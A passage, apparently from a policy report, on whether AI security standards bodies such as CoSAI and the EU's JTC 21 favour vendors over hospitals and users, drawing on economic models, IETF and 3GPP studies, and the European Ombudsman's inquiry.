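The large vendor is $1.5 million better off, although the audit costs it as much as it would have cost its rival. The gain depends on the price increase of $2,000 per hospital. With no increase, the large vendor would earn $7.5 million, which is less than before. It needs an increase of at least $500 per hospital to earn as much as before. With the full $2,000 increase, it would still gain if its own audit cost $3.5 million and its rival's cost $2.5 million.

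The hospitals pay $2 million more, and the small vendor loses $2 million. After subtracting the large vendor's gain, the net loss is $2.5 million, the cost of the one remaining audit. So the audit is worth having if it prevents more than $2.5 million of harm a year, but the large vendor profits from it whether or not it does.

This works only if the hospitals keep buying at the higher price, and if the small vendor cannot share the cost of an audit with others and believes that the large vendor will stay. Hviid and Olczak show that the strategy is profitable whenever each extra competitor cuts a firm's profit by less than the previous one did, which holds in most standard models of competition among a few firms. They conclude that firms have an incentive to "gold-plate" regulation, and they warn officials to be wary of companies that seem to argue against their own interests.

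Expensive rules can still be good ones. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post about Sam Peltzman's work on the economics blog Conversable Economist, uses US drug approval as an example. Requiring proof that a drug is safe and effective may well benefit the public, but large companies can afford to provide that proof much more easily than small ones. Salop and Scheffman also allow that buyers can be better off even at a higher price if a standard makes them value the product more.

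CoSAI's voting rule gives small vendors some protection. If at least twelve of the 18 security vendors on the board are small enough to fear a costly audit, they can block one. Small companies that never joined have no veto, which is partly why critics worry that a planned standards authority for frontier AI would shut out rivals.

### Choosing who approves the standard

Vendors can also choose which standards body to take a proposal to. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses that choice as a three-stage game. First, a sponsor asks a body of its choice to endorse the proposal. The body then examines the proposal, learns things about its quality that outsiders can't see, and accepts or rejects it. Finally, buyers decide whether to adopt it.

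Standards bodies differ in how much they care about the sponsor's profit compared with the buyers' benefit. A body that is friendlier to the sponsor approves more often, but buyers know this and give its approval less weight. The sponsor therefore wants the friendliest body whose approval buyers will still trust.

*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) models a standard's value to buyers as *a* + *b* + *c*, where *a* is the strength everyone can see, *b* is the hidden quality the body discovers, and *c* is the value of any concessions the sponsor makes, such as cheap patent licences. Buyers adopt an endorsed standard if they expect this sum to be at least zero.

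Suppose hidden quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and +10, and the sponsor offers no concessions. A fairly mature standard has a visible strength of −2, so buyers would expect to lose 2 by adopting it and would refuse it without an endorsement. If a body rejects everything with hidden quality below −6, the proposals it passes have an average hidden quality of +2, which offsets the expected loss and makes buyers just willing to adopt. The sponsor then has an 80% chance of approval. For an untested standard with a visible strength of −6, the body has to reject everything with hidden quality below +2 before buyers will adopt, and the chance of approval falls to 40%.

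Sponsors therefore take weak proposals to strict bodies and strong proposals to friendly ones. A vendor may choose a strict forum mainly because buyers doubted its product, rather than out of public spirit. The sponsor of the weak standard can also improve its odds by making concessions. A concession worth 4 to buyers would bring the chance of approval back up to 80%, which is worthwhile if it costs the sponsor less than half its profit.

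Buyers have little protection. In both examples they break even on average, but half of the endorsed standards leave them worse off than adopting nothing would. Even this protection depends on their freedom to refuse a standard. If a law or purchasing rule requires them to follow any endorsed standard, the sponsor no longer has to convince them and can choose a body that approves everything. Buyers then lose an average of 2 from the mature standard and 6 from the untested one.

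Buyers also need to know which bodies are strict. A hospital that can't tell them apart will trust them all equally, and vendors will then choose the most lenient. The Los Angeles policy has this weakness because it doesn't define a "recognized" assessor. In the model, buyers protect their own interests, but when a hospital adopts a poor standard, some of the harm falls on patients, who had no say in the choice.

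The neat sorting also depends on having many bodies to choose from. When there are few, Chiao and colleagues expect friendly bodies to demand large concessions and attract weak standards, while strict bodies ask for less to attract strong ones. Their data on nearly 60 bodies broadly fit both patterns. AI security in 2026 looks more like the case with many bodies, since Okta and Nvidia launched separate alliances within a few months of each other.

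Lerner and Tirole don't conclude that governments should step in. In their model, regulation can't improve on the sponsor's own choice when a standard is mildly attractive, and partial regulation makes matters worse when the standard is attractive. The model assumes that buyers are well informed and free to refuse a standard, so its results are less reassuring about standards that buyers have to follow.

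### Consensus as a contest of waiting

Once a proposal reaches a committee, the members still have to agree. Farrell and Simcoe model this as a war of attrition, a contest that ends when one side gives up. Two firms each propose a design, and each knows the quality of its own design but not of the other's. The firms can't pay each other or compromise, and both would rather have either design than none. The firm whose design wins earns more from it than the other firm does. Farrell and Simcoe call this difference "vested interest", and it may come from patents or existing products.

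Waiting costs both firms money. A firm with a poor design has less to gain by winning and more reason to hope that the other design is better, so it gives up sooner. If the firms are otherwise alike, the better design wins. The delay thus reveals information that neither firm could credibly give by praising its own work.

The loss depends on the vested interest. One of Farrell and Simcoe's examples uses a Pareto distribution, in which most designs are mediocre and a few are excellent. With an average quality of 2, their formulas give the following values after subtracting the loss from delay.

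| Method | Winner's earnings compared with the loser's | Value after delay |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin at once | Any | 2.00 |
| Wait for consensus | Equal | 2.67 |
| Wait for consensus | 1.5 times | 2.29 |
| Wait for consensus | 2 times | 2.00 |
| Wait for consensus | 3 times | 1.60 |

When the winner earns twice as much as the loser, the delay cancels out everything the committee gains by finding the better design. At any higher ratio, choosing a design at random would be better.

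Few committees would accept a coin toss, so Farrell and Simcoe suggest letting a neutral member break the deadlock. This member doesn't need technical knowledge, but must wait for weak proposals to drop out before picking one of the rest. This would be difficult under CoSAI's rules because, if everyone votes, the board's twelve other members can settle a dispute among the 32 sellers only when at least 21 sellers already agree.

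CoSAI's patent promise should help more, because it reduces vested interest. Starting before companies have built products around their own designs would also help, but members would then know less about what will work. For example, the internet's designers fixed the length of its addresses early, which left too few addresses.

The result that the better design wins holds only if firms differ solely in the quality of their designs. A large firm may be able to wait longer because it needs the standard less, and Farrell and Simcoe accept that this could favour its proposal. If everyone expects one firm to set the standard, as computer makers may once have expected of IBM, the others may give way immediately, regardless of whose design is better. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) treat following a leader as an alternative to negotiating in a committee, with its own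 advantages and drawbacks.

The assumption that any standard is better than none also fits safety rules poorly, because a vendor that would have to redesign its agent may prefer to have no rule at all. It can then hold out indefinitely, and the delay harms patients.

Committees sometimes compromise. When the negotiators of a modem standard reached an impasse, they included both competing protocols. This is even easier with guidance, because a committee can always add another control to its list of recommendations. A committee of security vendors could avoid a long fight by recommending every member's type of product, leaving hospitals to pay for them all.

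### The case for letting sellers write

Sellers know things that outsiders don't, such as which attacks got past their guardrails and how each fix affected the product's speed. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislatures and agencies can't gather the detailed and fast-changing information they would need to regulate AI well. But he also cites Olson and Stigler to warn that large technology companies will shape the rules meant to constrain them. He proposes relying on general law instead, such as liability for harm. Even then, a court or a hospital needs to know which controls are practical, and often only vendors can tell them.

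Sellers also need buyers to believe them. In the basic model of *Certifying New Technologies* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2005), a standards body can certify a technology effectively only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. A consortium whose guidance keeps failing would be of little use even to its sponsors. The body's legal form may also help. *Intermediaries Revisited* (2011) argues that certifiers have often become non-profits or member-owned organisations because these forms leave less to gain from careless work. CoSAI's non-profit host fits this pattern, though vendors still hold most of the votes.

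Vendors also suffer from one another's failures. If one company's agent gives patients the wrong drugs, hospitals may stop buying agents from anyone. Suppose guidance that costs $2 million to write would prevent failures that would otherwise cost the industry $20 million in lost sales. A vendor with a quarter of the market would save $5 million, so it would willingly pay for the whole project and let its rivals use the result for free. Olson calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small". The logic that keeps 100,000 users away from the committee also explains why a few large companies might write and give away guidance that users could benefit from but would probably never organise to produce.

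This motive applies only to failures that buyers hear about and blame on the product. If a hospital blames a wrong dose on a nurse's mistake, vendors lose no sales. Confidential incident reporting, as in the exchange that Nvidia's alliance has proposed, could help vendors learn from failures but also weaken their commercial reason to prevent them.

Finally, rival sellers check each other. If a chip maker tries to write its own hardware into a standard, a cloud company has good reason to object, and its engineers will understand what the clause does. A vendor can't claim for long that a safeguard is impossible if a competitor already sells it. This check is probably the best argument for committees with many sellers, but it works only when some seller stands to lose. If a clause moves a cost from all the vendors to the hospitals, no vendor has a commercial reason to object, even if they compete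 fiercely on everything else.

### Where the predictions differ

Both accounts predict that vendors will outnumber users, that large companies will pay for most of the work and that sellers' proposals will often succeed. Finding any of these in a committee is therefore weak evidence for one account over the other. They differ more about what the standard contains and when it changes.

| What to look at | If sellers use the standard to serve themselves | If sellers mainly contribute expertise |
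|---|---|---|
| Who has to do the work | Absent deployers, even where vendors could do it more cheaply | Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply |
| Fixed costs such as audits | High, with little evidence that they reduce harm | In proportion to the risk, with cheaper routes for small firms where these are safe |
| Which failures the text covers | Mainly those that cost vendors sales | The most harmful ones, including those that buyers can't trace to a vendor |
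| Large buyers join the committee | Duties move back to vendors | Details improve, but the division of duties hardly changes |
| A law makes the standard binding | Requirements on vendors become looser | Requirements follow the evidence as before |

The row on large buyers needs careful interpretation, because participation bias would produce the same change. Large buyers may also push costs onto others, for example by moving a duty from hospitals to vendors that would have to spend more to perform it. If duties shift after large buyers join, the shift is stronger evidence that the earlier text was skewed when engineers who work for neither side agree that the new arrangement prevents more harm for the same money.

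A single standard can also fit both accounts. If rivalry keeps sellers honest, the standard should be fair among vendors, because any vendor that lost out would have objected. Its flaws should be in the clauses that cost vendors nothing and leave hospitals with the expense or patients with the risk.

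## Statistical studies of who gets their way in standards committees

To test these predictions, researchers need to see failed proposals as well as successful ones, so much of the best evidence comes from two bodies with unusually full records. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is an open community of engineers that writes the standards the internet runs on. The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes standards for mobile phones. Studies of these bodies measure who contributes, whose proposals succeed and how long agreement takes, but not whether a different standard would have served users better.

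### Taking part and having influence

A company that wants to shape phone standards can send engineers to 3GPP's committees and join outside consortia, where it meets many of the same companies. Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, followed companies over time to see whether joining these consortia helps them shape the standards. An earlier working paper by Leiponen reports that companies in outside technical consortia contributed significantly more to new 3GPP specifications. Once a company had become central in the committees, it could influence the outcome further through change requests, which are formal proposals to amend a specification.

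A company with a lot at stake may join more consortia and also write more proposals, without one causing the other. Leiponen's published version tries to address this with events such as a merger of consortia, which changed companies' contacts without the companies choosing it. That makes a causal effect more plausible. But a contribution is only an attempt to influence a standard, and the committee can reject much of what a company submits.

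Delcamp and Leiponen (2012), in *Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia*, found a related effect on research. They combined membership lists from 32 wireless consortia between 2000 and 2005 with data on "essential" patents, which cover inventions that anyone following a standard has to use. Companies that met in technical consortia were significantly more likely to cite each other's patents in later essential patents. The citations could mean that the companies were avoiding duplicate work, which would help phone buyers too, or that they were steering the standard towards inventions they already owned.

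AI security has the same kind of overlap, since the companies on CoSAI's board also meet in the Frontier Model Forum and elsewhere. If the phone results apply here too, a hospital that joins only CoSAI may find that other members have already settled their positions before a discussion starts.

Hearing about a proposal early also seems to matter. For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Büthe and Mattli surveyed American and European companies about their experience with international standards, and concluded that companies had more influence when their national system passed on information early and represented them effectively abroad. This helped European companies at ISO and the IEC, while American companies were better placed in international accounting, so coming from a rich country wasn't enough to give a company influence. The surveys rely on companies' own judgement of their influence,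 which may be wrong, especially if a company never heard about a proposal that hurt it.

Committee chairs may have more influence than ordinary members. At the IETF, a working group's chair decides when the group has reached "rough consensus", which the IETF has never formally defined. *Global Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (Baron and Kanevskaia, 2021) studies the competition for such posts. *Unpacking 3GPP standards* describes a database of 3GPP's chairs, attendance, contributions and votes. Baron compiled it with a co-author at Qualcomm, which has a large commercial interest in phone standards.

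Counting how many committee chairs a company supplies doesn't show how those people used the position. Companies that contribute most are also likely to supply many of the chairs, so their proposals might have succeeded anyway. A better test would compare how a committee treats a company's proposals before and after one of the company's employees becomes chair. The 3GPP database has most of the information needed for this.

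The evidence is therefore clearer that participation helps companies than that it harms the public. Companies probably get more of what they want when they participate more, but users may also benefit if the most active companies have the most knowledgeable engineers.

### Well-known names and early drafts

Anyone may submit a proposal, called an Internet Draft, to the IETF. In the early 2000s about 80 new or revised drafts arrived each week, averaging 23 pages, and staff announced each one by email. When they were busy, usually just before a meeting, they often saved time by replacing authors' names with "et al." Readers could still find the names on the draft's front page.

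Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, used this habit as an accidental experiment. They examined 3,719 drafts that people had submitted on their own initiative between 2000 and 2003, and treated anyone who had ever chaired a working group as a well-known author. Their simplest estimates imply these chances of publication:

| | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No author had chaired a group | 5.5% | about 0.5% |
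| At least one author had chaired a group | about 15.5% | about 4% |

Unknown authors did worse when staff hid their names, probably because they did this in busy weeks, when every draft got less attention. Former and current chairs lost a further 6.6 percentage points, which Simcoe and Waguespack attribute to the missing name. This cut a chair's advantage from 10 points to 3.4, so the name accounted for about two-thirds of it. The published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), puts the share at "up to three-quarters".

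These are large effects from a small number of cases. Staff hid a chair's name on only 127 drafts, so the 6.6-point difference amounts to about eight publications. When Simcoe and Waguespack also accounted for authors' earlier publications, hiding a chair's name no longer made a separate difference, but hiding the name of someone with many publications did. Readers may have been responding to authors' publication records rather than to their rank as chair.

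Attention seems to explain much of the effect. IETF members discussed a draft on more email lists when the announcement showed a chair's name, and drafts with even one or two more lists or messages were much more likely to be published. The names made no difference for 1,326 drafts from working groups, which had often requested the drafts themselves. A hospital pharmacist who sends CoSAI an unsolicited proposal is at a disadvantage because she first has to persuade busy people to read it.

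It's less clear that the public lost anything. If the IETF had published poor work because chairs wrote it, chairs' documents should have been cited less than other people's. Instead, later IETF documents cited them more, and patents cited them about as often. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively conclude that authors' names were a reasonable guide to quality, though IETF members may also cite prominent colleagues out of deference. Citations also can't measure what users lost if many good drafts by unknown authors expired because nobody read them.

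The evidence that first drafts have an advantage is weaker. The IETF published 47% of working-group drafts and only 7% of individual ones. Early adoption by a group clearly helps, but some of the gap must reflect groups choosing drafts on subjects they already want to cover. Drafts also go through many revisions, with an average of nearly eight versions per published standard in another set of IETF data. That number doesn't show how much of the original survived, or whether a company kept the one clause it cared about.

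To measure first-mover advantage properly, a researcher would have to compare first and final texts and check whether equally good proposals did worse when they arrived second. Neither IETF study does this. The evidence for first-mover advantage in committees is so far mostly indirect. Early information seems to help, and early attention can determine whether a draft is published or expires. A company that has already built a product around its proposal may have a further advantage, but that comes from having the product as well as from writing the draft.

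### Commercial interests and delay

In 1993 about half of IETF participants worked in the private sector, and by 2001 more than 80% did. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, submitted 94 drafts between 1992 and 1994, and Carnegie Mellon University came second with 51. From 1992 to 2004, Cisco submitted 1,787, more than Nortel and Microsoft together. Columbia, the most active university by then, submitted 220.

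Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, asked whether this change slowed the IETF down. He measured commercial interest by the "suit-to-beard ratio", the share of organisations on a working group's email list with commercial addresses. But commercial groups might take on harder technical problems, which would cause delay even if nobody fought. Simcoe therefore compared standards with the IETF's informational and experimental documents. These go through the same publication process, but the IETF doesn't endorse them, so companies have less reason to fight over them.

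The main comparison covers 773 standards and 393 other documents. Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents, so a 30-point increase would add 234 days, or about eight months. The average standard took 774 days.

| How Simcoe made the estimate | Extra days per percentage point | Extra time for 30 points |
|---|---|---|
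| Main comparison | 7.8 | about 8 months |
| Only among documents from the same working group | 5.4 | about 5 months |
| Allowing for drafts that change category | 12.3 | about 12 months |
| Standards alone, without a comparison group | 4.2 | about 4 months |

The main estimate is larger than the previous one partly because the other documents appeared 3.3 days sooner for each point of commercial participation. Standards themselves took only 4.5 days longer per point. The eight-month figure therefore depends on the assumption that standards would also have sped up if companies had nothing to fight over. That's plausible, but for a reader who doubts it, a figure closer to four and a half months is more appropriate.

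Another problem is that authors who meet strong opposition may give up on a standard and publish the idea as an informational document, which would hide some of the conflict. Simcoe corrects for this using words such as "must" and "shall" in the first draft, which suggest that the authors originally wanted a standard. The corrected estimate is higher but much less precise. All four estimates link commercial conflict to longer delays, so it probably did cause delay, though the exact amount is uncertain.

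Drafts with an academic or non-profit author were delayed about five months longer in the main comparison. When only documents from the same group are compared, the estimate falls to three months and is no longer statistically significant. Simcoe suggests that academic and non-profit authors had less to trade, because a large company can give way in one committee in return for support in another. If this explanation is right, a patient group with one seat on one committee would have little to bargain with, even if it had the same vote as everyone else.

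The finding on delay comes closest so far to showing public harm, because users may wait months for a standard they need. But Simcoe doesn't estimate how much the wait harmed them. In the same data, standards that took longer were later cited more often. The extra time may have improved them, or companies may have fought longest over the most important standards. The *American Economic Review* published the final version of the study (Simcoe 2012).

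The suit-to-beard ratio also doesn't separate sellers from buyers, so a bank that uses networking equipment counts as a "suit" just as Cisco does. By a similar measure, 38 of the 44 organisations on CoSAI's board are companies, or 86%, which isn't far above the IETF's share in 2001. CoSAI won't necessarily be slow, because most of its work is guidance and its members may have less to fight over than companies whose products have to connect to each other.

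### What bodies ask of their sponsors

Chiao and colleagues tested the forum-shopping model by comparing the written rules of 59 standards bodies, mostly in computing, electronics and telecommunications. They gave each body up to four points for friendliness to sponsors, with one point each for being a special interest group, having only corporate members, approving standards by simple majority and being founded after 1995. They also scored each body from zero to two on how much it requires of sponsors in patent licensing and in settling disputes.

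The two scores had a correlation of −0.53, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. As the model predicted, bodies that were friendlier to sponsors usually asked less of them. Bodies that required royalty-free licences, for example, averaged 0.6 points for sponsor-friendliness, compared with 1.6 for the others. The relationship was stronger in fields where many bodies competed.

Chiao and colleagues started from existing lists of standards bodies and followed references to others, so the 59 they studied may not be typical. They couldn't include bodies that had already failed. Only about five bodies (9%) had royalty-free rules, and about five had a procedure for settling disputes, so a few different cases could have changed some of the comparisons.

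Such scores can miss who holds a body's board seats. CoSAI would get a point for its age and perhaps another for being a special interest group, but none for membership or voting, because it admits universities and needs a two-thirds majority for specifications. It also requires board members to give up certain patent claims. It would therefore look fairly friendly to users, although sellers hold 73% of its board seats. The study tests whether sponsors and bodies match up as the model predicts, and such a match is a private benefit to sponsors. It has no data on whether users did better with standards from stricter bodies.

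### Security failures that users don't notice

Internet and phone standards mostly exist to make products work together, and users usually notice when they don't. Security flaws are harder to notice than incompatibility, even within a single standard. IP Security, the busiest working group in Simcoe's data, considered 123 proposals for protecting internet traffic. Two computers that follow different rules for setting up an encrypted connection can't connect, so users notice quickly. But if both use the same weak encryption, the connection works normally while an eavesdropper can read the traffic.

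Suppose a fault in a data format garbles one message in every 100. A hospital that sends 500 messages has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. Now suppose the hospital must choose between two guides to AI guardrails. Each year, attackers get past the guardrails at 5% of hospitals that follow the first guide and 10% of those that follow the second. Hospitals trace half of these attacks to the guardrail, so each year a hospital would have a 2.5% chance of discovering a failure with the first guide and a 5% chance with the second. At those rates, it could follow the worse guide for a decade without finding out.

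If a thousand hospitals followed each guide, they would discover about 25 failures a year with the first and 50 with the second. They could probably tell the guides apart if they shared their reports, but not if each hospital or its vendor kept the reports private.

The finding that participation brings influence probably applies to security committees too, because influence depends more on contacts and effort than on the subject. But the same influence could do more damage in security, because a company that weakens security guidance may never hear a complaint, while one that pushes a bad design into a phone standard risks dropped calls and angry customers.

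Well-known names are probably also a less reliable guide to quality in AI security than in internet engineering. An internet engineer's reputation comes partly from designs that other engineers have built and used, which is some evidence that the designs are good. An AI security company can become well known for selling popular products even if nobody has measured how many attacks its guardrails stop.

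Simcoe's result on delay is the hardest to apply to AI security standards, because his method detects conflict only among participants. If vendors quickly agree on a clause that hospitals will have to pay for, it may be because the people who would have objected weren't there.

Simcoe's separate estimate for the IETF's security groups is 6.5 extra days per percentage point, but it is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero or more than twice the average for all groups.

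The contrast between compatibility and security standards has limits, because some compatibility faults stay hidden for years and a tester can expose a security flaw by attacking a system on purpose. Such attacks would also allow a better study of influence. CoSAI's public repositories could show which proposals its members accepted and who made them. A researcher could then build agents that follow the accepted and rejected versions, attack both and count how often each one fails. A similar study of ISO would need its committees' cooperation, because they normally share working drafts only with members.

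## Head counts and interviews from Europe's AI standards committee

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) writes the harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, set it up in 2021, and the Commission formally asked them for AI standards in May 2023. Once the Commission approves the standards, companies that follow them gain the presumption of conformity. Nobody publishes a list of the committee's members, whereas CoSAI, whose guidance has no legal force of its own, publishes the names of its board members.

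A JTC 21 working group is drafting prEN 18282, a cybersecurity standard for high-risk AI systems. Its scope includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on AI-specific weaknesses (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18282*, 2026). That makes it the closest thing in European law to the guidance that CoSAI and OWASP write.

JTC 21 is still the best-documented committee in AI, mainly because a campaign group counted its members, interviewed some of them, and then filed a complaint that required the Commission to answer questions in writing.

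### Two counts of one committee

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, published *Bias baked in*. For the report, its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, then added people whom other posts or conference profiles described as involved in the committee. They found 143 people in total.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
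|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55% of the people on the list, the figure that Corporate Europe Observatory emphasises, but companies alone are well short of a majority. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms. Most of those firms had only one person on the list, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

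The list of 143 names is incomplete, since the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 and all 143 names were right, companies and consultancies could make up anywhere from 39% to 68% of the experts, depending on who the other 57 were. Several people involved told the researchers that the list seemed accurate, but the researchers couldn't confirm every name.

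Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason why some groups would advertise their membership more than others. That seems doubtful, because consultants may win clients by mentioning it, while employees of large companies have less to gain from publicity and some may prefer to avoid it. These errors in the head count would partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much.

In January 2025 the European Commission accepted that industry "still represents the majority of participants", but thirteen months later it told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The later figure came from a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. Only members and a few officials can open the platform that holds the results, so outsiders can't check how many people answered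 or who counted as independent.

How the consultants were classified could explain much of the difference. If all 24 consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list had called themselves independent, industry's share would fall from 55% to 38%, and a count of the same 143 people would support the Commission's newer claim. Neither count shows who was paying the consultants.

Better official figures don't seem to exist. The Commission says it has no statistics on affiliation, and that the platform's membership list shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

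### The national bodies that vote

JTC 21's working groups draft the standards, and the national standards bodies vote on them. Each body decides its position in a "mirror committee" of members from its own country. A few bodies publish their committee's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory's national counts have a firmer basis than its LinkedIn search.

Industry makes up more than half of the French committee, academics and researchers 18%, and civil society 4%. In the UK, which still takes part in European standards work after Brexit, more than half of the 89 members come from industry and two from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members are from industry. These three countries may not represent the rest, especially since most bodies keep their membership lists private.

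EU law recognises one organisation each to represent consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses in the standards process, but none of the four can vote. A consumer expert can win an argument in a working group, but national delegations, most of which she has never met, then decide the matter.

However, these organisations have real influence over drafting. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, whose standards are among the most important for the Act. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. Counting seats would give these people the same weight as a member who never attends.

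Many committee members may be inactive. An officer on one national mirror committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and "maximum five" write the standards. If that is typical, a committee's membership list is a poor guide to who writes its text, and the writers could be more or less balanced than the full membership.

### What insiders describe

Corporate Europe Observatory also interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards. They described several ways a large company can gain more influence than its number of experts alone would give it.

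A company with offices in several countries can join the standards body in each of them. One anonymous expert recalled that people from seven countries raised their hands to make similar points and turned out to "have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said she had seen an expert defend a comment by a colleague from the same company in another country's delegation.

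This matters because JTC 21 works by consensus. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, speakers at its meetings are identified only by name and country. A newcomer who hears seven countries agree may reasonably think an objection is hopeless, even if all seven speakers work for the same employer. CoSAI's rule of one steering-committee vote per legal entity would address part of this problem, but JTC 21's working groups mostly don't vote.

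Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. They have to present the position their national committee agreed on, so they can't simply vote as Microsoft would like, but they can choose what to stress. An anonymous member said a delegate can abstain "in a way that gets everyone else to object" or support a proposal without conviction.

Interviewees also suspected that large companies pay consultants to sit on national committees in countries where the companies have no office. Consultants don't have to declare their clients publicly, and both Deloitte and EY have several people on JTC 21. This suspicion is the weakest of the claims, because Corporate Europe Observatory names no client and cites no contract. Without public disclosure, an honest consultant also has no easy way to disprove it.

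Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, described how companies supply first drafts. Work often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, and "those who already have a policy can set the frame," he said. A company can submit its existing internal policy, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change to comply.

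Shrishak's account describes first-mover advantage, which the IETF studies couldn't measure directly. The advantage can be innocent, since an internal policy that engineers have used for years may be the best draft available. Shrishak doesn't identify a clause from a company's policy that survived into a JTC 21 standard, so his evidence that companies have the opportunity to shape standards this way is stronger than his evidence that they have done so.

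Most of the named critics worked for consumer, labour or civil-liberties groups, which have their own interest in stricter rules, and no named employee of a large technology company responds to them in the article. This makes the comments of Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, useful. He agreed that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profits "even when the latter mobilise everything they can", and said that many participants prefer standards based on best practice over enforceable requirements.

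Corporate Europe Observatory also objects that Microsoft hosted a plenary meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024 and that Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November, but providing a meeting room is poor evidence of influence over a standard. The Commission replied that national bodies take turns as host and choose the venue, and that a university hosted the meeting after Dublin.

Some of the barriers can be explained without corporate tactics. An expert from a non-profit said it took nine months to get access to the documents. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that gathering her members' comments and attending the meetings was a full-time job. Experts also usually pay for their own travel. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reported similar obstacles for civil society in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), including the time the work takes and the difficulty of following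 the process. Mélanie Gornet and Hélène Herman, who interviewed JTC 21 experts for *A peek into European standards making for AI* (2024), describe both geopolitical and economic interests. That fits some members' suspicion that the real contest is between European companies and American or Chinese ones, and that consumers have only a minor part in it.

These accounts come from different people and agree that cost, time and unfamiliar procedure make it hard to take part, so participation bias at JTC 21 is well supported. The evidence for deliberate capture is weaker, because nearly all of it comes from a few interviews, several of them anonymous.

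### The Commission's defence and the Ombudsman's decision

The Commission called industry's majority "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical". It later added that companies are the main users of harmonised standards, because they need the legal certainty the standards provide.

That is a good reason for companies to take part, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know which companies do. Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for publication of experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, minutes and working documents, and for a better balance of interests. It wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission answered that the conflict-of-interest rules for those groups would exclude every company that provides AI, and with them much of the necessary expertise. That is probably true, but requiring people to name their employer or client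 would exclude nobody.

On disclosure, the Commission relied on CEN and CENELEC's status as private bodies with their own rules. Under their code of conduct, participants need consent to reveal who said what outside the official minutes, or whom the speaker worked for. Their regulations keep working documents inside the organisations. The Commission also argued that releasing preparatory texts would harm the business of CEN and CENELEC's members, who sell the finished standards.

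In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. She opened an inquiry that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards "form part of EU law", although private organisations write them.

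The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, and that the ruling therefore doesn't cover drafts, agendas or minutes. Anjinho was not fully satisfied, and wrote in April 2026 in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court had left open whether the public interest might also require disclosure of such documents. Once a standard is law, it is too late for someone reading the minutes to object to it.

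On 25 November 2026 she found no maladministration, according to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions.

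The Ombudsman's decision doesn't prove that JTC 21 is balanced or that industry has captured it, because she was judging the Commission and has no authority over CEN, CENELEC or their members. Her most important finding for the standards themselves is that the Commission's review is meaningful. Seven Commission officials observe the committee's work, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials checked every draft. No public authority does a comparable check of CoSAI's guidance before it is published.

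### Late drafts and a shorter procedure

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025. The cybersecurity draft was due out for public comment (the enquiry stage) by 27 August that year. It went out in May 2026, more than eight months late, and CEN-CENELEC now lists publication for 12 January 2027. That would leave companies less than eleven months before the first high-risk duties apply in December 2027.

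Most of the other standards are also unfinished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status sheet from Luxembourg, lists JTC 21's quality management system standard, EN 18286, as published by July 2026. The committee's standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and datasets were still in development.

Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees thought large companies might be deliberately causing delays to keep the work at ISO, where they are stronger. The Commission's demands may also have slowed the work. Its February 2025 review found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered.

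Simcoe measured how much commercial conflict slows the IETF, but nobody has done the same for JTC 21, so the charge of deliberate delay remains a suspicion. Not all companies gain from waiting, either. Postponing a duty saves money, but a small firm preparing for the Act without a standard has to guess what will count as compliance.

In October 2025 the technical boards above JTC 21 lost patience. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out two exceptional measures meant to deliver the standards by the end of 2026:

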